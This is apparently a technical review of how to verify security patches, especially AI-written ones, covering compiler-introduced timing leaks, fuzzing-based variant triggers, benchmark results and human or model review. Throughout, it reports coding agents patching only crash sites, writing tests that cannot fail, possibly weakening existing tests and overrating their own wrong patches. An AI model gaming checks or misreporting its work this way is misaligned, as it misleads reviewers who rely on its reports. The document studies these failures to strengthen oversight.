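Even a conditional move can cause a leak. In BearSSL, a cryptographic library, the compiler generated code that used one to select an address based on a secret bit and then loaded the value at that address. The code had no branch, but the memory access revealed the bit.

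Schneider and colleagues built eight cryptographic libraries with more than 20 compiler versions for six types of processor. They ran each compiled program in an emulator with different keys, kept all other randomness fixed, and compared the branches taken and memory addresses accessed. They excluded leaks they knew to be in the source code. Of the 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had at least one memory access that did.

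Some of these leaks were in HACL*, whose source code is formally proven to contain no such dependence. The proof was sound, but it covered only the source code, not the compiler's output. The study didn't measure how many of the leaks an attacker could exploit.

Turning off optimisation reduced the number of leaks but didn't eliminate them. Newer compilers seemed to introduce more leaks, probably because they optimise more aggressively. Harmless-looking edits could also cause leaks. One widely used function had compiled safely everywhere until the researchers moved the mask selection into a separate function. A model that tidies constant-time code while repairing something else could easily make the same change.

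Compilers can also introduce timing leaks into comparison loops. Once such a loop has recorded a difference, its result can't change, so a compiler could legitimately make the loop exit early. According to *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025), the replacement of constant-time memory comparisons with leaky versions is a recurring problem.

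Tests should run on the binary that users will receive, built with the same compiler version and settings. *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) reports that current decompilers can remove leaks when they turn a binary back into source-like code, so a program that isn't constant-time can pass an analysis of the decompiled code.

Python and JavaScript developers mostly don't have to do this testing, because `hmac.compare_digest` and `timingSafeEqual` come with the language or its runtime. The people who build the runtime have to test those functions.

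### Compiler support for constant-time code

In August 2025, Trail of Bits proposed a way for developers to mark code that LLVM should keep constant-time, in *Constant-Time Coding Support*. A developer would write `__builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)`, and the compiler would keep the selection free of branches through every step. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) reports that in early tests at ETH Zürich, the function preserved the constant-time property at every optimisation level.

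Tatham (2025), in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, pointed out that on some Arm processors the guarantee holds only while a setting called DIT is on. The new function also can't correct a mistake in the surrounding code. For example, Trail of Bits' published demonstration searches a table of 16 entries with a loop that covers only eight. It would run in constant time but return zero for half the table, so functional tests have to run alongside timing tests.

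One LLVM reviewer, Friedman (2025), remained "generally skeptical of this approach" in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*. On 22 May 2026 the change was still waiting for approval, and LLVM's automatic test report (2026) showed one failure among about 88,000 tests, in the test for the new function. The list of new built-in functions in LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1 doesn't include it. Developers should check that their compiler supports the function before they or a model rely on it.

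*FreeSBee* (2026) describes a pipeline that finds and removes timing leaks while it compiles a program. The pipeline's developers check the binary by calculating its shortest and longest possible running times under a model of the processor. They then apply Welch's test to real measurements to look for any remaining dependence on secret data.

### Pairing a model with a leak detector

A detector can check a model's proposed repair and report what still leaks. *ZeroLeak* (Tol and Sunar, 2023) tried this with the models of the time. The detector, Microwalk, identified the leaking line and the type of leak, and a program put these details into a prompt for the model. Tol and Sunar then tested the new code for correct behaviour and ran Microwalk again.

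*LLMs can do it better* (Tol and Sunar, 2024) reports that GPT-4 repaired 97% of the leaks in a small collection of C programs, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 and 35% for Llama 2. A repair counted as successful if it kept the original function and the detector marked it as secure within five attempts. Repairing 33 leaks with GPT-4 cost $1.34, about four cents each.

These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better on the same programs. The more lasting problem is that the experiment used the same detector, Microwalk, to guide the repairs and to grade them. A patch that leaks only on an input Microwalk wasn't run on would count as a success. A stronger experiment would grade the final code with a second tool of a different kind.

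The detector is nevertheless a better judge than the model's own reading of the code. *QuArch* (2025), a set of questions about computer architecture, includes a function that looks for duplicates with this condition:

```c
cond = (elements[i] == elements[j]) && (i != j);
```

In C, the program evaluates the right side of `&&` only if the left side is true, so the amount of work can depend on the secret elements. The correct answer is therefore that the function can leak, but according to an answer printed with the question, apparently from a model, all the comparisons run unconditionally. A compiler might produce code that evaluates both sides, since doing so is harmless here, but confirming this requires inspecting the binary.

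In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model to suggest ways for an iPhone app to spy on other apps through information that the operating system exposes. A separate checker rejected suggestions that were impossible or revealed nothing measurable, and the system found 39 previously unreported sources of information. The study didn't involve repairing code, but a reviewer can similarly use a model to suggest where a patch might leak, then test each suggestion with a measurement or trace.

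Trail of Bits' *constant time testing*, a set of instructions that a coding agent can follow, recommends running dudect continuously, using TIMECOP to locate any leak dudect finds, and adding formal verification where the stakes justify it. That order works if the project has a quiet machine for dudect. On shared build servers, it makes more sense to run TIMECOP on every change and dudect less often, because TIMECOP's result doesn't depend on what else the server is doing.

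Tol and Sunar cite a survey of people who write cryptographic libraries, in which 61.4% didn't know of tools that test for timing leaks or didn't use them. An agent that can set up such a test may therefore help more than one that only writes the fix.

### A procedure for a web service

Most web services use a standard comparison function and a slow password hash, so the greatest risk is a code path that skips one of them.

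1. Run a linter rule over the whole project, and read each comparison it reports. Search separately for uses of signatures, tokens and password hashes, since the rule can miss them.
2. Check that each comparison calls the language's constant-time function, and run the functional tests for secret comparisons from the previous section.
3. List every way to log in, reset a password or present a key, including older interfaces and server modules.
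4. For each password path, count the hash calls for a missing account, an ordinary one, a disabled one and one without a usable password. Require the same number for each, and check that the dummy hash uses the same cost setting as real ones.
5. Run these tests on the code before the patch as well. A test for the leak that the patch repairs should fail there. If it passes, it isn't testing the leak.
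6. Before release, time logins on a quiet copy of the service. Romijn used 30 attempts per username to check Django's fix, and the real username then fell near the middle of the range. This catches large gaps that the counting tests overlooked, but it can't show that smaller ones are absent.

Keep the timing measurements out of the tests that block ordinary changes. A test that fails at random soon teaches people to ignore it.

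### A procedure for a cryptographic library

A library needs stricter tests, because it may run on many kinds of processor and close to an attacker.

1. Write down which inputs are secret and which results the function may reveal. Mark them in the test code.
2. Build the library with every supported compiler, optimisation level and processor type. Run the functional tests on those binaries.
3. On every change, run TIMECOP or a similar tool on the same binaries, with inputs that reach error paths and unusual lengths. Investigate each alarm, and record the reason for accepting any that remain.
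4. Use a symbolic or formal tool on the small functions that handle keys directly. Note any time limit or restriction on the inputs, since an unfinished analysis proves nothing about the rest.
5. Each night, run dudect or RTLF on a dedicated machine for each important type of processor. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting, and calculate the number of runs from it.
6. Include a deliberately leaky function in the same measurement. If the test doesn't catch it, discard that night's results.
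7. Repeat all of these steps after a compiler upgrade, even if the source hasn't changed, and release the binaries that passed.

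## Testing that the flaw is gone and the program still works

Most security flaws, unlike timing leaks, change what a program does, so a reviewer can learn a great deal by running the patched version. The checks below go roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the program build? | Compile a clean copy with the patch |
| Does the known attack still work? | Run the proof of concept |
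| Do related attacks work? | Run variants of the proof of concept |
| Do the old functions still work? | Run the existing tests |
| Does valid input give the intended result? | Compare outputs, and run a test with the correct answer for this flaw |
| Has a new weakness appeared? | Scan the changed code, and look for new errors on harmless input |

Published success rates for patching agents are often based on only one or two of these checks. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets. Three of them, including SEC-bench, accept any patch that stops a single proof of concept.

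### The build and the known attack

A successful build doesn't prove that the program contains the fix. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave two coding agents vulnerabilities from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven autonomous systems had looked for vulnerabilities in open-source programs and repaired them. One program, Mongoose, was built from a single file that combined its source files, but the crash reports named the separate files. The agents patched the separate files and missed the combined one, so the built program didn't contain the fix.

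The next step is to rerun the proof of concept. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires the attack to work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again after the patch is removed. This guards against setups in which the attack never worked or stopped working for an unrelated reason. All 23 patches in the paper's trial passed, but passing shows only that a patch stopped one particular attack.

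Running a trigger once may not be enough to show that a flaw is gone. One of the AIxCC vulnerabilities, in the Linux system manager systemd, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each trigger 100 times by default, while systems that ran a trigger only once discarded valid ones. Le and colleagues ran each of their triggers ten times.

### Variant triggers from fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. It can turn one proof of concept into dozens of related ones. Shen and colleagues used it in PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects that they published in September 2026.

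They designed PatchBench to prevent two shortcuts. To stop agents from simply patching the place where the program crashed, they chose vulnerabilities that developers had fixed outside the functions on the stack trace. To stop agents from reciting a memorised patch, they moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. They also prepared a reference fix for each task by hand. For each vulnerability, they then generated test inputs as follows:

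1. A directed fuzzer started from the original trigger, followed the same route through the program up to some branch, and then departed from it. It ran for ten minutes.
2. A general-purpose fuzzer explored the program more widely for another ten minutes.
3. The researchers ran all these inputs on the vulnerable program and on the version with the reference fix. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program became additional triggers. Inputs that crashed neither version became harmless inputs, which they used later to compare behaviour.

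The directed fuzzer was much more productive. It found a median of 33 new triggers per vulnerability, compared with four for the general-purpose one.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, three of them from AIxCC. The table shows the share of tasks in which a patch passed each stage. The average in the middle column is calculated from their figures for the individual agents.

| Agent | Stops the original trigger | Stops all triggers | Also preserves behaviour |
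|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Testing with additional triggers therefore lowered the average success rate by about 17 percentage points, and the behaviour checks lowered it by another 21. Scoring by the original trigger alone made the agents look 1.83 times as successful as they were. It also ranked some agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the original trigger in 96.2% of tasks but solved 42.3%, while OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped it in 77.9% and solved 44.1%.

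The most common fault was repairing only the crash site, as in mruby. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it, but other inputs carried the same bad values to other arrays. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original trigger but failed a later check, 41 had this fault.

The drop is probably larger than it would be for an average vulnerability, because every PatchBench task uses a vulnerability whose cause is away from the crash. The instructions may also have contributed. To check their work, they gave the agents one command to compile the program and another to run the original trigger. An agent that also had some of the variants could have corrected more of its mistakes. A team that supplies variants should hold a few back to test the patch, since an agent can fit its patch to the triggers it sees.

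Outside a benchmark, nobody has a reference fix for sorting crashing inputs by cause. If an input still crashes the patched program, the patch may be incomplete, or the input may have triggered a separate bug. Comparing the type of error and the code it occurs in with those of the original crash usually helps, but a person may have to decide.

A team can also fuzz the patched program directly, as two of the seven AIxCC finalists did. One of them, Shellphish, fuzzed for five minutes before submitting a patch, and all of its submitted patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues caution that this perfect record probably reflects strict filtering and the particular vulnerabilities Shellphish patched.

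### What the existing tests miss

In PatchBench, agents passed the projects' own tests in 79.9% of tasks on average. In the trial by Le and colleagues, the strongest model passed such tests for 94.6% of the bugs, so the tests ruled out only about one in twenty of its patches.

Zhang and colleagues had two experts examine patches for the AIxCC vulnerabilities. All of the patches had passed the build, the triggers and the existing tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 (38%) from Claude Code and 26 of 57 (46%) from a simpler agent. Both agents ran on a Claude model from early 2025, so current agents may do better. The competition's two top-scoring systems did better at the time, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches judged incorrect.

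Some of the rejected patches changed what the program produced. One for the image library libavif gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. Another, for the archive library Commons Compress, should have checked that symbolic links didn't point outside the target folder. Instead, it converted relative links into absolute ones, so an extracted archive would no longer match the original. For several infinite loops, the agents added a fixed limit on repetitions and left the cause in place.

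Comparing outputs can catch such changes even if nobody has written a test for them. Shen and colleagues recorded the outputs, such as decoded values or generated files, that each program produced from the harmless inputs and compared them with those of the reference fix. They first ran the reference version three times and discarded inputs whose results varied.

Without this comparison, the average success rate would have been 8.1 points higher. The researchers also inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check, and all were wrong. Claude Code failed in a similar way when it rewrote a loop in assimp, a library for 3D models. The change stopped an overflow but altered the number of faces in the resulting model. The AIxCC system Buttercup stopped an overflow in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

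Some bad patches pass all these checks. Shen and colleagues found by manual review that about 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that had passed them still left part of the root cause in place. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that more fuzzing may not solve this, because a patch can pass every replayed input while another path to the defect stays open.

### PHP's range() bug and the maintainers' test

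When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test for it. The study by Le and colleagues and the earlier *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) use the same PHP bug to show how much such a test can reveal.

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, '0')` mixes a number with text. PHP is supposed to convert the text and return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. The vulnerable version crashed:

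1. The function gives each argument a type number, such as 5 for a decimal number and 6 for a string.
2. If either type number is 6 or more, the code adds the two together. A total below 12 means that at least one argument isn't an ordinary string, and the code treats both as numbers.
3. In the crashing call, the type numbers are 5 and 7. They add up to 12, the same as for two strings.
4. The code therefore treats the decimal number as a string, reads memory at a meaningless address and crashes.

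Yu and colleagues describe type 7 as an array, and Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`. But in the title of the maintainers' test, the call is `range(9.9, '0')`, so the function must also use type 7 for a one-digit string.

PHP's maintainers replaced the addition with a separate check of each argument, so mixed calls go to the code for numbers. An automatically generated fix kept the addition and inserted a check, just before the code reads the strings, that reports an error if either argument isn't a string.

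| Check | Maintainers' fix | Generated fix |
|---|---|---|
| Program builds | Pass | Pass |
| Proof of concept no longer crashes it | Pass | Pass |
| Existing PHP tests | Pass | Pass |
| `range(9.9, '0')` returns the ten expected numbers | Pass | Fail |

The call that crashed PHP was valid input. Running it as a proof of concept only checks whether PHP still crashes, so the generated fix passes even though it produces an error message instead of the answer. The maintainers' test makes the same call but also checks the answer. Yu and colleagues found that developers usually write such tests this way, taking the proof of concept and adding the result that a correct program should give.

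### How many patches fail a maintainers' test

The study by Le and colleagues is the Northwestern University trial that Pogorelec reported on. It covers 112 bugs in 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Three generations of Claude models attempted all of them, with these results:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the maintainers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
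| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Of the 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash, 33 failed the maintainers' tests. From the oldest model to the newest, the rate of passing those tests rose by 16.9 points, and the rate of stopping crashes rose by 12.5. These figures don't support Le and colleagues' claim that the models improved much more slowly on the maintainers' tests than at stopping crashes. The gap between the two rates is large but shrinking, and newer Claude models than these now exist.

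Yu and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested three repair systems on 209 vulnerabilities in 20 projects. More than 40% of the patches that had passed the proof of concept and the existing tests failed the maintainers' tests. Two researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

In the Northwestern results, feedback helped the agent stop crashes, which it could check for itself, more than it helped the agent pass the maintainers' tests. Build instructions produced the 20-point gain in crashes stopped on C and C++ bugs mentioned earlier, but the share of maintainers' tests passed rose by only eight points, from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. When the agent received a readable proof of concept for Go programs, it stopped 16 more crashes but passed only four more maintainers' tests.

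Sometimes the test setup causes a correct fix to be counted as a failure. In Fiber, a web framework for Go, an agent fixed the bug correctly but also edited a test file that the maintainers had changed. The evaluation program couldn't insert the maintainers' test into the edited file, so it marked the fix as failed. Le and colleagues estimate that such conflicts can affect up to 32% of cases in a run. They now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests. A team should also restore its existing tests before running them, since an agent may have weakened or deleted one.

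### When a valid fix fails the test

As the review of SusVibes showed, a maintainers' test can be tied to one fix and reject another that is just as safe. *PatchEval* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, found the same problem in some of its tests and released a corrected version for 230 vulnerabilities in July 2026. The failures reported in the two studies of maintainers' tests may therefore include some valid patches.

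The objection doesn't apply to the generated PHP fix, because PHP is meant to accept the call that the fix rejects. When a patch fails a maintainers' test, the reviewer has to check whether the expected result follows from the program's documented behaviour or only from how its developers wrote their fix. A patch that passes may still be flawed. In the study by Yu and colleagues, a little over 70% of the passing patches were equivalent to the developers' own, while the rest had problems such as poor performance.

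Comparing outputs has the same weakness on a larger scale, because someone who knows what the program should do still has to judge the differences. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews results from PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently. Among 877 plausible patches for ordinary Python bugs, the developers' full test suites showed that 68 were wrong. PatchDiff flagged 260, of which 215 had passed those suites. People examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

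### When no reference fix exists

A team repairing a newly found vulnerability has no reference fix or maintainers' test, but it does have the vulnerable program, which usually behaves correctly on ordinary input. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses that program as the standard. The patched program should behave differently on the attack and the same on every input that the old program handled without crashing.

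One example is a bad patch for OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The vulnerable code turned a file name into a position in a table without checking that the position was inside the table. The patch added the missing check but also reversed an earlier condition by mistake, so the program rejected every name it had read successfully. The crash disappeared because the attacker's file name was rejected too. The patched code compiled and passed the project's tests.

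| Input | Vulnerable program | Developers' fix | Bad patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that leads outside the table | Crashes | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Valid name | Creates the file | Creates the file | Refuses it |

One valid name is enough to expose the bad patch, and you can find one without having a correct fix. In a trial that included 251 patches with changed behaviour, existing checks caught 6% of them and this method caught 64%. A model that looked for inputs that exposed the changes by reading the code without running it caught 79%, though such a model can also report differences that don't exist.

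Good fixes sometimes change behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC repair, the old program continued after one kind of error, and the developers' fix made it stop. Sarker and Lahiri's method flags this as a difference, so they leave each result for a developer to review. In mruby, too, the vulnerable program produced some wrong results without crashing, and a correct fix has to change them.

The method can also miss a bad fix. In the code that Yu and colleagues print for the PHP bug, calls whose type numbers add up to less than 12 never reach the check that the generated fix adds. The fix therefore changes only calls that used to crash, so comparing the patched program with the old one on working calls would show no difference.

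For such cases, the team can write its own version of a maintainers' test. Someone uses the documentation to work out what the program should do with the proof of concept, and records that as the expected result. If the input is malicious, the right result may be a refusal, but the nearest valid input needs a test too. Ideally, they do this before reading the patch, because a plausible patch can influence what they expect. If an agent drafts the test, a person should check the expected result, since an agent that misunderstands the program may make the same mistake in both the test and the patch.

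### Looking for new weaknesses

A patch can pass all of these tests and still add a vulnerability, because nobody has a proof of concept for a flaw that didn't exist before. Among the AIxCC patches that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, one for systemd removed a call that freed memory, causing a memory leak. An added `break` statement in the network proxy shadowsocks made part of the encoding code unreachable.

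A useful test for C and C++ programs is to run harmless inputs under AddressSanitizer or a similar tool. In PatchBench, agents passed this test in 95.7% of tasks on average, and the three best passed in about 98%, so new memory errors on ordinary input seem uncommon. The test does not detect a missing permission check or weaker encryption, because neither causes a memory error.

Static analysis covers more kinds of flaw. The reviewer can compare the warnings before and after the patch and read only the new ones, as Sajadi and colleagues did, though most of these will be false alarms. A warning that disappears doesn't prove that the flaw is fixed, because the patch may have rewritten the dangerous line in a form the rule doesn't recognise. Neither PatchBench nor the Northwestern trial included static analysis, so there is no comparable figure for how many bad patches it would remove.

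Even the broadest recent benchmark doesn't measure whether fixes introduce new flaws. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks in eight programming languages, made by adding new vulnerabilities of 185 types to real open-source projects. Agents received the code and a description of what an attacker might try, but had to find the vulnerability themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in the November 2026 results, repairing 67.1% of the tasks per attempt and 79.2% at least once in four attempts. Login and session code was among the hardest to repair, with the best agent repairing 59.8% of those tasks, compared with 79.5% for cryptography and secrets.

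A patch passes CWE-bench if it blocks the attacks on the planted vulnerability and the project's functional tests still succeed. If it also adds an unrelated vulnerability, the score doesn't change unless one of those tests fails. Timing leaks (CWE-208) aren't among the 185 planted types, so a patch that replaced a constant-time comparison with `==` could pass.

To make their tests fairer, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of models and human reviewers look for bad patches that passed the tests and good ones that failed. They then replaced checks that depended on one particular fix. They have also published the final patches from 4,400 attempts at 100 of the tasks, which other researchers could now examine for new vulnerabilities.

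### A minimum set of checks without fuzzing

A small team can do most of this with the project's own tests, a free static analyser and a copy of the unpatched program.

1. Restore any existing test files that the patch changed, and review those changes separately. Build the old and patched versions from clean copies with the same settings.
2. Run the proof of concept ten times on each version. It should work on the old one and fail on the patched one. Remove the patch and confirm that the attack works again.
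3. Write several related attacks by hand. Change the value, the encoding and the operation, and try every other endpoint or function that reaches the same code. Where there is a limit, test the last allowed value and the first forbidden one. Keep at least two of these attacks from the agent.
4. Run the full test suite on both versions and compare the names of the failing tests. The same number of failures can hide a new one.
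5. Write a test that states the correct result for the proof of concept and for the nearest valid input. Take the expected results from the documentation, or ask a maintainer.
6. Collect a few dozen ordinary inputs, such as sample files or recorded requests without personal data. Choose some that reach the changed code. Run them on both versions and find the reason for every difference in output, stored data or error messages.
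7. Run a static analyser on both versions and read the new warnings. For C and C++, repeat the tests with AddressSanitizer. If the patch touches passwords, tokens or keys, add the timing tests for a web service or library.

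## Reviewing and approving a model-written fix

After a patch passes the tests, a reviewer still has to judge whether it removes the real cause and whether its side effects are acceptable. For example, when LiteLLM's developers restricted connection previews to administrators, they could not have learned from any test whether ordinary users still needed those previews.

### What reviewers ask for and what they do

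Most reviewers don't accept a security change merely because it passes the tests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience from 31 countries. They asked how likely each person was to accept a change that had passed the automatic tests, without asking for more explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

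| Change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap for security code is small because hardly anyone would accept such a change unexplained, whoever wrote it. The survey may exaggerate all three gaps, since the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation. The middle row gives a good reason to keep security fixes separate from restructuring, because a reviewer has to trust two things at once when a patch does both.

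In their comments, respondents asked for a test that fails before the change and passes after it, a threat model (a description of who might attack and how), confirmation from the person responsible for that part of the code, and a plan for undoing the change. One had started inspecting tests with "maximum scrutiny" because models often write tests that cannot fail.

People may be less careful in practice than they are in a survey. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two developers caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One saw that a profile page took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any concerns remained, and it mentioned the risk of denial-of-service attacks. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security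 or were satisfied with vulnerable code.

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a larger sample of 1,293 security-related pull requests by five coding agents in public projects. The projects merged 61.5% of those they had closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. For people's pull requests in the same projects, the figures were 79.2% for security and 83.5% for everything else.

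Reviewers therefore seem especially wary of agents' security work, but much of the gap comes from size. When the description had fewer than 70 words, projects merged about 86% of agents' security changes, slightly more than other changes with similarly short descriptions. Only when descriptions were longer did projects merge a smaller share of security changes than of other changes, 53.4% compared with 60.2%.

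Most of the pull requests with short descriptions closed within minutes. Some were probably trivial, and in other cases the approver may have been the person who asked the agent for the change. But a few minutes is rarely enough to trace other paths to a flaw. Siddiq and colleagues counted merges without checking whether the patches were correct, so the merge rates don't show how well reviewers judged them.

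In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the requester's past success rate strongly predicted whether a pull request was accepted. A good record is a sensible reason to read someone's patch sooner, but it is weaker evidence that the patch is correct if a model wrote it.

Even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a fix is valid. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had three Google engineers judge 52 patches for five bugs. Every patch had passed the test that reproduced its bug. Each engineer first wrote their own list of what a valid fix required. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They understood the root causes differently and disagreed about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable.

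The three engineers then agreed on a shared rubric for each bug, which stated the root cause, listed the requirements and gave examples of good and bad fixes. Three new engineers used these rubrics on the same patches and reached a kappa of 0.66. The change of people could explain some of the improvement, but pairs of the original engineers also agreed more when they used the same rubric.

### An experiment on people who patch with a model

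Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, designed a controlled experiment on how using a model affects people who repair vulnerabilities. They expected people using a model to work faster but produce more "fake fixes", which pass the functional tests but fail at least one security test.

Each participant gets two practice tasks and four that count. Each task is one vulnerable Python file from an open-source project, with a description of what the program should do. Participants must find the vulnerability themselves. One group repairs two of the files by hand and the other two with a model, and a second group does the reverse, so that people of varying skill attempt every task both ways.

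Participants can run a visible set of functional and security tests as often as they like. When they submit a patch, the system also runs hidden "Ghost Tests", which try other ways to exploit the flaw. The researchers confirmed that correct patches pass these tests and the original code fails them.

The researchers plan to recruit 60 freelance developers. Their 2026 paper gives results from a pilot with eight PhD students, who used GPT-4o mini and had 20 minutes for each task:

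| Result | By hand (16 submissions) | With the model (16 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed the functional and all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

The results for the fake fixes went against what the researchers expected, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion. Even if the model made no difference, both would fall in the same column about half the time by chance.

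The participants' comments are more useful to a reviewer. Participants knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities, and they trusted the model's output without much checking. Some noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass. For the main experiment, the researchers have extended the time limit to 30 minutes and added two newer models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. That experiment will still test people who write fixes with a model, so it won't show how well a second person reviews those fixes.

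Earlier experiments, which Biolo and colleagues summarise, mostly involved new code and had mixed results. In a trial with 47 people, Perry and colleagues found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code in four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 people and found only marginal differences in security. Serafini and colleagues made ChatGPT recommend MD5, a broken hash function, and found that warnings didn't stop people from relying on it. A banner reminding reviewers to check AI-written code may therefore have little effect.

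### Models as reviewers

A model can read every patch at little cost. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on 115 patches for 48 bugs. These patches, too, had passed the test that reproduced the bug, but human raters found only 44 of them valid. The judge received the bug report, the patch and one of four kinds of reference. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Reference | Valid patches accepted (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) |
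|---|---|---|
| Rubric that people had corrected | 41 | 22 |
| The same kind of rubric, as a model drafted it | 29 | 19 |
| Free-form rubric from a model | 36 | 35 |
| The official fix | 37 | 29 |

With the corrected rubric, the judge's rejections were reliable. Of the 52 patches it rejected, 49 were invalid, but so were 22 of the 63 it accepted. Such a judge can reduce the number of patches that people have to read, but people still have to review the ones it accepts.

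Human reviewers changed 44 of the model's 50 draft rubrics, mostly to delete needless requirements, and nine drafts contained errors such as a wrong root cause. Both the reviewers and the model had the official fix to work from, which nobody has for a new vulnerability.

The model judge tended to wrongly accept the patches that people found hard to assess. It accepted 8 of the 46 invalid patches on which the human raters had agreed immediately, but 14 of the 25 on which they had at first disagreed. Adding a model to a human review therefore gives less protection than two independent reviewers would.

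1Password's graders used the official fix as their standard, which was one of the weaker references in this test. The official fix for Copy Fail was faulty.

Models do better when asked directly about vulnerabilities. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver to prove that 89 pieces of model-written code were vulnerable, then asked each model to review its own code. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, or 79%. Because all the samples were vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

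Dedicated review tools can do much worse. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, September 2025) found that Copilot's reviewer frequently missed SQL injection and unsafe loading of stored objects, and commented mainly on style and spelling. The study is more than a year old and the tool may have improved since, but a review without comments is still poor evidence that a patch is safe.

### When a model grades its own patch

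Models judge their own work less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for ordinary issues from SWE-bench and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The models gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

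The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated patches that passed the project's tests from those that failed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half.

| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Next turn | 0.92 |
| Same reply | 0.89 |

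The chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 1% to between 8% and 11%. The models raised their ratings most for incorrect patches, which are the ones a review has to catch. Letting them reason more didn't consistently help. Just telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, so the bias seems to depend on the patch appearing in the model's own earlier output.

This problem is easy to remedy by starting a new session and submitting the patch as if it came from someone else. But the 0.99 doesn't mean a fresh review is nearly perfect. The bad patches in this experiment had failed the tests, whereas those that Gemini judged for Shi and colleagues had already passed a test, and errors that a test misses are usually harder to see.

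Mierczuk and colleagues used fresh sessions, but their two models still graded their own work differently. One model may just have been a stricter grader.

### Who gives the final approval

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that model-written security fixes need oversight from skilled engineers who know the codebase. Anthropic advised 1Password to run the patch first but also to keep experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities". The two differ on where to put effort first, and the evidence favours Anthropic's order because a failed test gives reviewers something definite to agree on.

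The companies that make repair tools also use human reviewers, at least for now. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its repair agent CodeMender, researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to a project. A model judge also checked whether a change preserved the program's function, and the agent revised the patch when the judge found a problem. Using the judge to prompt revisions is sensible when its rejections are more reliable than its approvals.

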